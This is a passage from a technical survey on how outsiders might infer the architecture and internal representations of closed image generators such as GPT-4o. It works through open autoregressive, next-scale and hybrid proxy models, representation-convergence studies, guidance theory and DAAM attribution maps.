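A test for discrete tokens would address the gap in the classifier experiment more directly. *D³QE* (2025) passes an image through a fixed discrete autoencoder and measures how far its vectors lie from the nearest codebook entries. It also records which entries occur, because these often differ between real and generated images. A researcher could try this on GPT-4o's output, but would have to use a public codebook because OpenAI's is unknown. Pandey's signal faded quickly with a slightly different decoder, so a negative result would not show that GPT-4o uses continuous tokens.

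### How far the classifier should change one's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the verdict. For each possible design,

P(design | verdict) = P(verdict | design) · P(design) / P(verdict)

where P(verdict) is the sum of the products P(verdict | design) · P(design) over all the designs. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The priors express what someone might believe before the experiment, and the second column gives the assumed chance that the classifier would label each design's images as diffusion.

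| Design | Prior | Chance of a "diffusion" verdict | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR with diffusion decoder | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
| Raster-order AR | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.15 |
| Next-scale | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Pure diffusion | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.68, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. The next-scale design falls from 20% to about 1%, so the test nearly excludes it, but the test separates the other designs poorly. The hybrid is still five times as likely as pure diffusion, as it was before the test, because both designs would produce the same verdict. OpenAI's statement that the model is autoregressive is much better evidence against pure diffusion than any result from the classifier.

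The value of 0.5 for raster-order models is a guess, because the classifier was never trained on images from one. If it nearly always classified their images as diffusion (0.95), the posterior for raster order would rise to 25% and the hybrid's would fall to 62%. If it nearly always classified them as next-scale (0.05), raster order would drop to 2% and the hybrid would reach 81%. A few thousand images from LlamaGen would have been enough to estimate this value for at least one raster-order model.

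Nearly ruling out the next-scale design also assumes that GPT-4o's version would resemble the one in the training set. It could look much less similar if it used a different decoder or a diffusion upscaler. If that raised the chance of the observed result under a next-scale design from 0.05 to 0.3, the design's posterior probability would be 8%.

Running the classifier on more of GPT-4o's images would help very little, because they all come from one system. If the classifier mistakes that system's upscaler for a diffusion head, it will make the same mistake every time, so even a hundred "diffusion" labels in a row would not make the conclusion nearly certain. Adding more generators of each type would be more informative, particularly if the researchers kept some out of training to test whether the classifier recognises the design in an unfamiliar model.

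### Fingerprints of the newer GPT Image models

More recent work covers more generators but tests whether methods can identify the model that made an image, not the model's design. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes about 640,000 images, made up of real photographs and the output of 31 generators, with GPT-4o, GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-1.5 listed separately. On unaltered images, the best method identified the correct source 97.5% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

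GPT-Image-1 reportedly brought GPT-4o's image technology to developers, so the two should share an architecture. If their images were indistinguishable, any method would have to guess between them, and its average accuracy over 31 equally common sources could not exceed about 96.8%. The best method scored slightly higher, so it must have told the two apart at least some of the time. The difference might come from the weights or from how each product processes its images before delivery, so a fingerprint that separates two models does not prove that their designs differ.

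The fingerprints are also fragile. HiFi-Net, one of the methods tested, fell from 96.8% to 16.0% after moderate JPEG compression, although another, Omni-DFA, lost only about one point. Subject matter also has a large effect. When Mou and colleagues trained the methods on pictures of a single subject, such as cats or bedrooms, and tested them on other subjects, HiFi-Net averaged 56.4% and another method, UCF, dropped from 95.9% to 18.9%. Much of what these methods had learned was evidently how each generator draws particular subjects.

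The collection could be a starting point for a better test of architecture, because it includes the raster-order model Janus-Pro, the next-scale model Infinity and the hybrid GLM-Image. But with only one open model of each type, it would still be unclear whether a classifier had detected the type or the particular model. Janus-Pro's images are also 384 pixels wide, while most of the others are 1,024, so the classifier could again rely on image size.

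The newest OpenAI model in the collection is GPT-Image-1.5, so the collection doesn't cover Images 2.0, which has a rebuilt architecture, or any later model. With Images 2.5, OpenAI also began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images made through ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. The watermark changes the pixels of every one of these images, regardless of the architecture that produced it. A classifier trained to recognise OpenAI's images might therefore learn to detect only the watermark and nothing about the generator, and it might confuse OpenAI's images with Google's if those carry the same watermark.

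## Theoretical reasons to expect shared or different internals

Images reveal so little about the network that made them that outsiders may do better to reason from what such networks have to learn. Diffusion models and autoregressive generators learn from similar collections of captioned pictures, and both must turn a phrase like "a red cup on a blue table" into a plausible scene, which is a reason to expect some shared internal structure. But two networks can produce the same result in different ways, and interpretability findings are often about how a network produces a result rather than the result itself.

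### Do networks converge on similar representations?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks with different architectures, data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons. Fewer representations work for a network that must perform many tasks than for one that performs a few. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which rules out many alternatives. All three reasons apply to large text-to-image models, which have to draw almost anything a user asks for.

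Huh and colleagues compared pairs of networks by looking up each example's nearest neighbours in both and counting how many were the same. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks were more alike. Language models that read only captions were also more similar to vision models that saw only the matching pictures if they were better at language modelling. But this similarity reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours matched, whereas chance would give about 0.1 in a pool of 1,024 examples. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise. Two image generators might well be more alike than a language model and a vision model, but the vision models in the study recognise or encode pictures, and none generates them from text.

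In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that network size explains some of the reported convergence. Two unrelated sets of vectors look more similar when the vectors have more dimensions relative to the number of examples. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers also favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs to compare. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled one network's examples, so that pictures no longer lined up with their captions, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

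Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. When they measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall geometry, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured it by overlap between neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks become more alike in which examples they place close together but not in the distances between them, and they present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

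The distinction matters for semantic directions, the vectors that change one attribute of an image when added to a model's internal state. Suppose one network arranges faces by age along a straight line and another along an arc. Every face can have the same neighbours in both. Adding a fixed vector makes any face older in the first network, but in the second it soon moves the face off the arc. So shared neighbourhoods are a reason to expect that an AR generator represents age, but not that it has a single direction for it.

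A high similarity score between two transformers also doesn't necessarily reflect anything they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. The paper concludes that training drives representations apart, though some of the difference may come from CKA's sensitivity to network size.

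*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han et al., 2026) argues that researchers disagree about convergence partly because they use different criteria for it. It also argues that the criteria separately trained models reliably meet depend on the training procedure and objective. Denoising and next-token prediction are different objectives, so evidence of convergence between two diffusion models may not extend to a diffusion model and an AR generator.

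A more philosophical objection is that a similarity score may not show what an internal state represents. If a state is active for dogs and sometimes for wolves, it might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or it might represent "dog or wolf". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similarity measures based on covariance cannot resolve it, and a better test would examine how a network uses the state in a task.

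### Neurons that respond to the same things

Comparing single neurons across models provides more specific evidence than comparing whole representations. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) looked for neurons in different vision models that respond to the same parts of the same pictures. Dravid and colleagues generated 1,600 images with one model, ran them through the others, and correlated every pair of neurons across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each neuron was among the other's five closest matches. This typically left about 50 shared concepts, including faces, contours and the colour red.

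The eight models in the study included three generators, but all three were generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design that produces an image in a single pass. A follow-up added diffusion. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched neurons in one-step diffusion transformers with neurons in vision encoders, using 50,000 generated images. The number of matches grew with the size of the networks, roughly as

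matches = c · (number of neurons)^α

where α lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the shared fraction falls to 40% of what it was. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, which suggests that these matches, unlike high CKA scores, do depend on learning.

This makes it plausible that some neurons in a large closed generator respond to familiar visual concepts, but that most have no counterpart in an open model. Features spread over many neurons could still be shared, since the method compares neurons one at a time and would miss them. Neither study included an autoregressive image generator, so applying the findings from diffusion models to autoregressive ones is still an extrapolation.

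### Two pixels that usually match

Two models can produce identical distributions of images through different procedures. Suppose each image has two pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and the pixels match 90% of the time. One AR generator can choose the left pixel at random and then make the right pixel match it with probability 0.9. Another can do the same starting from the right. A miniature next-scale generator can first choose an overall shade, black or white, at random and then make each pixel match that shade independently with probability 0.947, which also makes the two pixels match 90% of the time.

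A denoiser instead refines both pixels together. Let m₁ express what pixel 1's own noisy value indicates about its colour, from −1 (certainly black) to +1 (certainly white), and define m₂ in the same way. The best estimate of pixel 1 is then

x̂₁ = (m₁ + 0.8 · m₂) / (1 + 0.8 · m₁ · m₂)

where 0.8 is the correlation between the pixels. Swapping m₁ and m₂ gives the estimate of pixel 2, so each pixel influences the other equally.

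All four procedures produce the same images in the same proportions. They differ when someone intervenes during generation by fixing one pixel as white and then observes the other pixel.

| Procedure | Right pixel white after fixing the left | Left pixel white after fixing the right |
|---|---|---|
| AR, left pixel first | 90% | 50% |
| AR, right pixel first | 50% | 90% |
| Next-scale, shade first | 50% | 50% |
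| Joint denoising | 90% | 90% |

Only one of the four models generates the left pixel first and uses it to determine the right one. An outsider could not identify that model even from a million finished images. A similarity score would not help either. If each model had a neuron that tracked the left pixel's colour, these neurons would correlate perfectly on finished images, but changing the neuron could affect the right pixel in only two of the four models.

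Large generators differ in the same way. A raster-order AR generator cannot revise a token after sampling it. If the top of a tower comes out leaning, the generator has to fit the rest of the picture around it. A diffusion model can still straighten the tower at the next step, so a finding about how it corrects its layout would have no counterpart in the AR generator. The AR generator also has to leave room at the top for things it will complete lower down. It may therefore form some kind of plan early on, but we can't predict from theory which layers or positions would hold it.

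These arguments make it plausible that diffusion and autoregressive generators encode some of the same information. A generator that reliably puts a red cup on a blue table must carry information about cups, tables and colours, whatever its design. But the arguments don't imply that both kinds of model hold this information in corresponding layers, steps or image positions, or that they use it in the same circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a computation).

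### Coarse structure before fine detail

If diffusion and autoregressive models built images in the same order, researchers would at least know when to look for a given kind of information. Diffusion models tend to settle large shapes before details. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation*, traced this to the spatial frequencies of natural images, where low frequencies correspond to broad shapes and high ones to fine detail. Dieleman (2024), in *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, developed the idea to link the two families directly.

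In a typical photograph, the power at frequency f falls roughly as C/f², with C a constant, while Gaussian noise has equal power at every frequency. Noise therefore drowns out fine detail first. In the noising scheme of Stable Diffusion 3, the signal at noise level t, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), remains stronger than the noise where

C / f² > (t / (1 − t))²

The highest detectable frequency is thus √C · (1 − t)/t. As generation proceeds from t = 0.8 to t = 0.2, it rises sixteenfold, from √C/4 to 4√C. At each step, the model roughly predicts the next higher frequencies from the lower ones, which Dieleman describes as approximate autoregression. Next-scale generators explicitly follow a coarse-to-fine order.

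Dieleman gives several caveats. The relation holds on average over many images, and a single picture can deviate from it. The boundary between frequencies that are detectable and those hidden by noise is also blurred, unlike the boundary between two tokens. The argument fails for audio waveforms because their power doesn't fall steadily with frequency.

In a reply titled *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) showed that diffusion doesn't need this coarse-to-fine order. They shaped the noise to match the image spectrum, so that all frequencies disappeared, and later reappeared, at the same rate. They describe the resulting image quality as on par with standard diffusion, although the scores varied with the noise schedule. For church photographs 128 pixels wide, one schedule gave an FID (lower is better) of 19.80, compared with 23.22 for standard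 diffusion, while another gave 24.05, compared with 20.09. These were small models working directly on pixels, so the result may not extend to systems like SDXL. Still, it shows that the coarse-to-fine order comes from the choice of noise and not from denoising itself.

Stable Diffusion adds its noise to latents instead of pixels. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports that power also falls quickly with frequency in the latents of modern image and video models, so the account isn't limited to pixels. But frequency is a poor guide to meaning. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured when diffusion models settle an object's class, its outline and its edges. For a feature Y, they compared the squared error of a denoiser that doesn't know Y with that of one that does:

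rate of information gain about Y = ½ · [error without Y − error with Y]

The rate is per unit of signal-to-noise ratio. They located its peak on a logarithmic scale, and this peak shows when the feature mostly emerges. They added the features one after another to avoid counting shared information twice, so the measurement for outlines covered only information that the class had not already provided.

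The method confirmed the frequency order for small images in pixel space. The order of class, outline and edges, however, depended on how the model encoded images. In pixel space, outlines emerged before class. Only latents built on features from DINOv2, a vision encoder, gave a clean sequence of class, outline and edges. Latents of the Stable Diffusion type departed from that sequence. Each encoding used a different network, which may explain some of the differences, and the models generated images from class labels, not prompts. Even so, a finding such as "the model settles the object's identity in the first ten steps" may not hold for another diffusion model, let alone for an AR generator.

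Coarse-to-fine order is therefore a design choice in both families. A diffusion model can work without it, while *SpectralAR* (2025) describes an AR generator that produces tokens from low to high frequency. A raster-order model instead fixes broad shapes and details together as it moves down the picture. If GPT-4o combines a raster-order backbone with a diffusion decoder, the frequency account could describe how the decoder renders the picture but not how the backbone composes it.

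### Why guidance works in each family

Classifier-free guidance, which strengthens a prompt's effect, uses the same formula in diffusion and autoregressive models but may work for different reasons. Theorists have explained its success in diffusion models through the equations that turn noise back into data. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that autoregressive generators have no such process and proposes a different explanation.

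One study tested LlamaGen and two larger autoregressive generators, Lumina-mGPT 2.0 and Emu3, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Without guidance, the models followed the prompt so weakly that they produced images of almost a single colour. Using only the difference between the prompted and unprompted logits produced images with too much texture. The researchers then filled the first 20% of positions with one repeated token and let each model continue. Even with a prompt, between 55% (Emu3) and 75% (LlamaGen) of the remaining tokens repeated it, and the figures without a prompt were similar. Because both sets of logits make repetition more likely, subtracting one from the other largely cancels this effect and leaves the texture information that the prompt contributes.

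Zhou and colleagues also proved that this can happen in a well-trained model. The proof uses a one-layer transformer and simplified images, each with a plain background and one short textured strip. Training brings the loss close to zero, but always choosing the most likely token still repeats the background to the end, because texture occupies only a small part of each image. A suitable guidance strength restores the strip.

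Extending the two-pixel example to a row of 1,000 pixels makes this less surprising. If each pixel copies its left neighbour with probability 0.9, always choosing the likelier colour gives a uniform row, while random sampling from the same, perfectly accurate model gives a row that changes colour about 100 times. LlamaGen normally samples at random, so the single-colour images exaggerate the problem that guidance has to solve in practice, and the explanation is probably incomplete.

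The research also produced a shortcut for computing the unprompted prediction, in which the model reuses the part of the attention output that comes from image tokens in the prompted pass. This saves about a quarter of the attention computation in AR generators with little loss of quality, and Zhou and colleagues report that the saving extends to diffusion models. Attention among image positions may therefore depend only weakly on the prompt in both designs. That shared property would be worth testing in other open models, but it wouldn't show that guidance corrects the same error in AR and diffusion models.

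## Open autoregressive and hybrid models as stand-ins

Theory does not settle which internals a closed generator shares with Stable Diffusion, but researchers can study proxy models in its place, which are open models that resemble what the closed one might be. They need several proxies for OpenAI's generators because OpenAI's statements and GPT-4o's images fit more than one design, and the company declined to classify the rebuilt generator in Images 2.0.

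### Discrete tokens, in raster order or by scale

Read literally, "autoregressive" suggests a transformer that predicts codebook entries in raster order, as LlamaGen does. Emu3, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), generates both text and images this way, without diffusion. Liquid adds image codes to the vocabulary of an existing language model. Janus-Pro, from DeepSeek, also predicts discrete tokens, but it has separate encoders for interpreting and generating images, so it is a poor proxy for a system that uses the same tokens for both.

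Emu3's successor, Emu3.5, is closer to a commercial system. According to *Emu3.5* (2025), it has 34.1 billion parameters in 64 layers and a codebook of 131,072 image tokens, and its images are comparable in quality to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The same image tokens can go to an ordinary decoder, which produces pixels in one pass, or to an optional diffusion decoder, which doubles the resolution and improves faces and lettering. Researchers can therefore compare the two images to see which properties come from the decoder. For example, running Yan and colleagues' classifier on both would show how much its output depends on the decoder.

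BAAI also converted the finished model from predicting one image token at a time to predicting them in parallel, with every position able to attend to the others. This made image generation about 20 times faster and took only a few billion tokens of training, compared with about 13 trillion for pretraining. If an internal feature survives the conversion, it doesn't depend on raster order. But the converted model started from the autoregressive model's weights, so this would not show that a diffusion model trained from scratch learns the same feature. A developer could also truthfully say that it trained an autoregressive model while deploying a converted version that generates the whole image at once, so such a statement is weaker evidence of how a closed model generates images.

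Infinity represents the next-scale hypothesis. Jiang and colleagues give the rule by which its token maps combine. After scale s, the image features are

f_s = Σᵢ₌₁ˢ upsample(lookup(rᵢ))

where rᵢ is the i-th token map, lookup replaces each code with its vector, and upsample stretches the map to the current resolution. A change to the first map thus spreads across the whole picture. Infinity's cross-attention makes methods from Stable Diffusion easy to adapt to it, but also makes it less representative of a system that puts text and image tokens in one sequence.

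### Hybrids with a small or a large diffusion part

Models in the MAR (masked autoregressive) family use a small diffusion head instead of LlamaGen's softmax to produce continuous tokens. This leaves no logits to inspect, so methods that rely on token probabilities won't run. MAR itself fills in masked positions and takes no text prompt. *MAR-GRPO* credits a later model, Fluid, with extending the design to text. NextStep-1 is a better proxy because its transformer predicts text and image tokens in sequence and has 14 billion parameters, while its head has only 157 million.

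Transfusion and BAGEL instead denoise the image inside the transformer that also predicts text. Diffusion determines the image's content in this design, so findings from diffusion transformers are most likely to apply here. OpenAI's 2025 statement makes this design unlikely for GPT-4o, but BAGEL is a reasonable proxy for Images 2.0 and later versions.

A language model can also pass its output to a separate diffusion model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3-o*, built such a system because of a hypothesis that GPT-4o sends tokens through an autoregressive model and then a diffusion model. Generation takes three stages:

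1. A frozen language model reads the prompt, followed by a set of learned query vectors that collect information about what to draw.
2. A diffusion transformer uses the resulting vectors to generate 64 CLIP features, which describe the picture's content.
3. A second diffusion model turns these features into pixels.

BLIP3-o doesn't generate the image token by token. Its queries are the same for every prompt, so the language model can process them in one pass, and the first diffusion stage determines which of the possible pictures is produced. When Chen and colleagues trained the system to predict the CLIP features directly, without that stage, repeated runs of a prompt gave almost identical images. Their later model, BLIP3o-NEXT, is closer to the design hypothesized for GPT-4o because an autoregressive network first samples discrete image tokens.

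These systems work, so the hypothesised design is practical, but that is no evidence that OpenAI chose it. Comparing the outputs of BLIP3-o and GPT-4o would not help much either, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP3-o on about 60,000 examples they made by prompting GPT-4o. Any resemblance could come from this data.

BLIP3-o suggests another explanation for GPT-4o's inexact copies. *Twins* (Gong, Cai et al., 2026) lists a PSNR of 14.7 for BLIP3-o's encoder and decoder on ImageNet photographs, compared with 20.7 for LlamaGen's tokenizer. GPT-4o scored 15.4, though on different images. An encoder that keeps a picture's meaning but discards most pixel detail could therefore produce copies about as inexact as GPT-4o's, even without a language model that redraws the scene.

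Some hybrids reuse weights from older open models. Emu2's developers started its diffusion decoder from SDXL's weights, then trained it to rebuild images from visual features. Many findings about SDXL may still hold in that decoder. But because it works from visual features, an attribution map for a prompt word would have to come from an earlier stage of the model.

### The panel of proxies and the 2026 releases

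GLM-Image, another two-stage hybrid, was released with open weights in January 2026. According to Hugging Face's *GLM Image*, its two parts received separate reinforcement learning, with feedback on aesthetics and prompt agreement for the autoregressive part and on fine detail and text accuracy for the decoder. A finding about spelling in GLM-Image could therefore concern either part.

The table matches the main hypotheses about a closed system with open designs. "Backward" means that each position attends only to earlier ones.

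| Hypothesis | Model and date | Backbone | Image tokens | Attention | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raster order | Emu3 (Sept 2024), Liquid (Dec 2024), Janus-Pro (Jan 2025) | Language-model transformer | Discrete | Shared sequence, backward | Single pass |
| Raster order, choice of decoder | Emu3.5 (Oct 2025) | 34.1B transformer | Discrete | Shared sequence, backward | Single pass or diffusion |
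| Next-scale | Infinity (Dec 2024) | Next-scale transformer | Discrete maps | Cross-attention to text | Single pass |
| Small diffusion head | MAR (June 2024) | Masked transformer | Continuous | Among all image positions | Head, then single pass |
| Small diffusion head | NextStep-1 (Aug 2025) | 14B transformer | Continuous | Shared sequence, backward | Head, then single pass |
| Diffusion in a shared transformer | Transfusion (Aug 2024), BAGEL (May 2025), HunyuanImage 3.0 (Sept 2025) | One model for text and images | Continuous | Text backward, image patches mutual | Single pass |
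| Language model feeding diffusion | BLIP3-o (May 2025) | Frozen language model and diffusion transformer | Continuous CLIP features | Learned queries attend to the prompt | Diffusion |
| Autoregressive tokens feeding diffusion | BLIP3o-NEXT (Oct 2025), GLM-Image (Jan 2026) | Autoregressive transformer | Discrete | Shared sequence, backward | Diffusion |

Some newer models don't fit these rows. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) cites LLaDA2.0-Uni, which is built on a diffusion language model, and Tuna-2, which replaces the usual pretrained vision encoder with pixel embeddings. A closed system from late 2026 could also have a design that nobody had published when researchers chose their proxies. Product labels don't help much in classifying models. For example, *Boogu-Image-0.1*, an Apache-licensed family for generation and editing, is presented as "unified", a word that fits nearly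 every hybrid in the table.

### The classification of HunyuanImage 3.0

The table lists HunyuanImage 3.0 with Transfusion because Tencent's description contradicts the next-scale label given by Jiang and colleagues, who assumed that the model used discrete tokens, cross-attention and ten scales. It is one of only two image generators in their study, so correcting the error leaves only Infinity and its video counterpart, InfinityStar, as their evidence on next-scale generation. Those two models share several developers.

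According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report*, the model handles image tokens the same way as Transfusion, and the later stages of training are consistent with this. MixGRPO adapts reinforcement learning to flow-matching models, and SRPO adds noise to an image's latent and removes it in a single step. Tencent also distilled the model to cut the number of denoising evaluations to between four and eight. None of these steps would apply to a generator that predicts discrete token maps, because it has no noise to remove.

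The confusion may come from Tencent's phrase "autoregressive framework" or from its training schedule, which raised the image resolution from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 pixels. That schedule moves from coarse to fine over the course of training, not within each picture.

It is unclear what Jiang and colleagues measured. They report that intervening on selected positions cut detections of nudity from 652 to 80, so they probably affected something relevant. The result would be useful evidence about hybrids if they counted denoising steps as scales and treated attention from image to text positions as cross-attention, but they don't describe any such adaptation. Until someone repeats the experiment with the architecture stated correctly, the result shouldn't count as evidence for either family.

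### How much "unified" models share

If a system uses the same representations to interpret and generate images, outsiders could learn about its generator by asking it questions about images. The design of some open models casts doubt on this approach. Gong and colleagues explain that discrete models can use one codebook for both tasks, while continuous models such as BAGEL often use vision-encoder features for understanding and autoencoder latents for generation. Such a model has to decode its own picture to pixels and encode it again to examine it.

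The two kinds of features also differ in structure. Gong and colleagues estimate that, for images of a single class, features from the vision encoder SigLIP2 vary along about 15 dimensions and latents from the FLUX.2 autoencoder along about 35. Knowing the class also narrows the SigLIP2 features far more than the latents. An attribute that forms a simple direction in one space may therefore not form one in the other, even within one product.

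A single transformer can also route text and images differently. HunyuanImage 3.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many subnetworks, called experts, and activates only some of them for a given token. Tencent recorded which experts were active while the model generated images for 1,000 prompts. The overlap between the experts used for text tokens and those used for image tokens shrank in deeper layers. Because this compares only text tokens with image tokens, it doesn't show whether the model uses the same experts to interpret images as to generate them.

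Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the link between the two tasks through behaviour. They turned 2,000 photographs into lists of objects, attributes and relations, such as "the bus is red", and derived both a prompt and a set of questions from each list. Each model generated a picture from the prompt and, separately, answered the questions about the original photograph. Automated judges scored every fact from 0 to 1, once for the generated picture (g) and once for the answer (u). The agreement score is

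agreement = average over facts of (1 − |g − u|)

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.706. BAGEL led the open models with 0.675, and Show-o, an early hybrid, came last with 0.509. A model can score high without getting the facts right. MMaDA, which uses diffusion for both text and images, reached 0.630 because it was often wrong in both tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second score, which multiplies the agreement on each fact by the average of g and u. MMaDA scored 0.144 on it.

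Wang and colleagues conclude that consistency depends on how closely the training objectives for text and images are coupled. They point out that models they call purely autoregressive averaged 0.387 on the accuracy-weighted score, while models that combine autoregression with diffusion averaged 0.319. Their data don't support this conclusion well. Both groups have the same unweighted average, 0.589. The weighted gap depends on Show-o, a hybrid that scored 0.054; without it, the hybrids average 0.451, which is higher than the purely autoregressive models' 0.387. Wang and colleagues also count BLIP3-o as purely autoregressive, although they describe it elsewhere as a language model combined with diffusion.

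Chance agreement is a more basic problem. Suppose every fact were simply right or wrong, and success in one task said nothing about success in the other. With an average G for generation and U for understanding, the expected agreement would be

G · U + (1 − G) · (1 − U)

For BAGEL, with G = 0.725 and U = 0.724, this gives a chance baseline of 0.60. Partial scores could only raise that baseline, so BAGEL's actual score of 0.675 is at most about 0.07 above chance. None of the nine models with an agreement score exceeds its baseline by more than about 0.10.

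Even this small excess needn't come from shared representations. A large red bus is easy to draw and easy to recognise, so two unrelated networks would also tend to succeed on the same facts. Comparing one model's pictures with another model's answers would measure how much agreement arises this way. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 together with GPT-Image-1.5, but reported only their separate scores on the two tasks.

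Low agreement is equally hard to interpret, because much of the difference in generation scores came from objects that were missing from the picture or that the automated parser failed to match. A generator can represent a bench internally and still leave it out of a crowded scene. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence for or against shared representations, and a closed system's answers about images are a weak guide to how it generates them.

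### Combining evidence from several families

With a panel of proxies, a researcher doesn't have to guess the closed system's design correctly. The probability that a finding holds for the closed system is a weighted average over designs:

P(finding holds) = Σ P(design) · P(finding holds | design)

The illustrative probabilities for GPT-4o after the classifier result are 70% for an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder, 15% for raster order, 14% for pure diffusion and 1% for next-scale. Another illustrative assumption is that a finding has an 80% chance of holding for a design in which researchers have already seen it, and a 40% chance otherwise.

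| Families in which the finding appeared | GPT-4o probabilities | Four equally likely designs |
|---|---|---|
| Pure diffusion only | 46% | 50% |
| Pure diffusion and raster order | 52% | 60% |
| Pure diffusion and hybrids | 74% | 60% |
| All three | 80% | 70% |

Hybrid models are the most important stand-ins for GPT-4o. Outsiders have little reason to think Images 2.6 uses one design rather than another, so each additional model family contributes about the same amount of evidence.

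This calculation probably understates the value of repetition. If a finding appears in a U-Net, a diffusion transformer, a hybrid and a raster-order model, its cause is probably something these models share, such as captioned training images or the task of following a prompt, rather than cross-attention, denoising or token order alone. A closed model would probably share that cause too, so the chance that the finding holds in an untested design should rise above 40%.

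The argument is weaker when the proxies are related. Emu2's decoder started with SDXL's weights, so a feature found in both may be one discovery counted twice. The same applies to Emu3.5 before and after its conversion to parallel prediction. Comparing related models helps isolate the effect of a single change, but a finding that holds across unrelated models is more likely to be general.

A finding that appears in Stable Diffusion and BAGEL but repeatedly fails to replicate in Emu3.5 and Janus-Pro is less likely to hold for GPT-4o's backbone. It could still hold for a diffusion decoder, so researchers should record which part of each proxy they tested.

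### Differences that remain even with the right architecture

An open model with the same architecture as a closed one could still differ in size. HunyuanImage 3.0 has more than 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion per token. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an autoregressive model with a trillion parameters that predicts groups of text, image, video and audio tokens. Baidu provides visualisations of the model's expert routing, but researchers can't use them to test a new direction or alter an activation, as they could with the weights.

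In Tencent's comparison on 1,000 prompts, more than 100 professional evaluators gave HunyuanImage 3.0 a relative win rate of 5% over GPT-Image, so the two were close in quality. They could still work differently, like the two-pixel generators. Tencent also compressed its model from 80 to 20 billion parameters, small enough for one consumer graphics card. Researchers could look for a feature in this version with less compute and then check it in the full model, though a feature that survives compression might still change in a larger model trained from scratch.

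Private data is harder to account for. OpenAI trains on material from partners and users, and a proxy trained on other images may divide up styles, products or faces differently. Researchers could train the same open architecture on several datasets and keep only the findings that recur, but they could not reproduce OpenAI's private data because they have not seen it.

Post-training can also change a model's internals, and HunyuanImage 3.0 went through supervised fine-tuning and then four other optimisation methods. Chen and colleagues released BLIP3o-NEXT's weights from before and after post-training, along with its data and code. Comparing the two versions would show which findings survive post-training in that model. OpenAI's post-training could still change its model more, or in different ways.

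Prompt rewriting is a problem even if the proxy is a perfect copy of the closed generator. If a chat model changes "a dog in the park" to a paragraph about a golden retriever at sunset, the generator receives that paragraph instead of the user's sentence. An attribution map for "retriever" would then show how the generator used a word the user didn't write, and an outsider who knows only the original prompt couldn't reproduce the map on the proxy.

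This gap widens when a model reasons before drawing. HunyuanImage 3.0 can reason in text tokens before generating the image, so researchers can run it with and without this step to see which choices move from the image stage into the text. OpenAI's thinking mode can also search the web. If a search result determines what a building looks like, part of the explanation is in a document outside the model, and a proxy would need the same document to reproduce the case.

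## Attention maps that link words to image regions

A proxy model is useful only if researchers can run their methods on it and trust the results. Attribution maps are a good test case because nearly every generator on the panel uses attention. Researchers have tried these maps, or closely related ones, on a U-Net, a diffusion transformer, a next-scale generator and a raster-order generator.

### DAAM on Stable Diffusion

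*What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) examines which parts of a picture each prompt word influences most. The usual attribution methods were impractical. Gradients would have required a backward pass through the network for every pixel at all time steps, and even small changes to the input produced pictures too different to compare usefully. The researchers instead used the cross-attention weights that Stable Diffusion already computes, and called their method diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM).

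Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel with different learned projections. For a given word k, every head in every layer produces one small map F at each denoising step. DAAM enlarges all these maps to the size of the picture and adds them up:

D_k(x, y) = Σ upscale(F_k)(x, y), summed over layers, steps and heads

DAAM makes a binary mask by keeping the pixels where D_k(x, y) is at least τ times the map's maximum, with τ between 0 and 1.

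Tang and colleagues tested the masks on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random, then outlined the objects by hand. They scored each mask by intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with the hand-drawn outline divided by the area the two cover together. With τ = 0.4, the masks averaged 60.7% on ordinary captions and 58.3% on those with swapped nouns. Marking the whole picture as the object scores about 20%, and CLIPSeg, a network trained to outline objects from a description, reached 71.6% on the ordinary captions. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 60% share three quarters of their area, so DAAM locates the right object but traces its edges only roughly.

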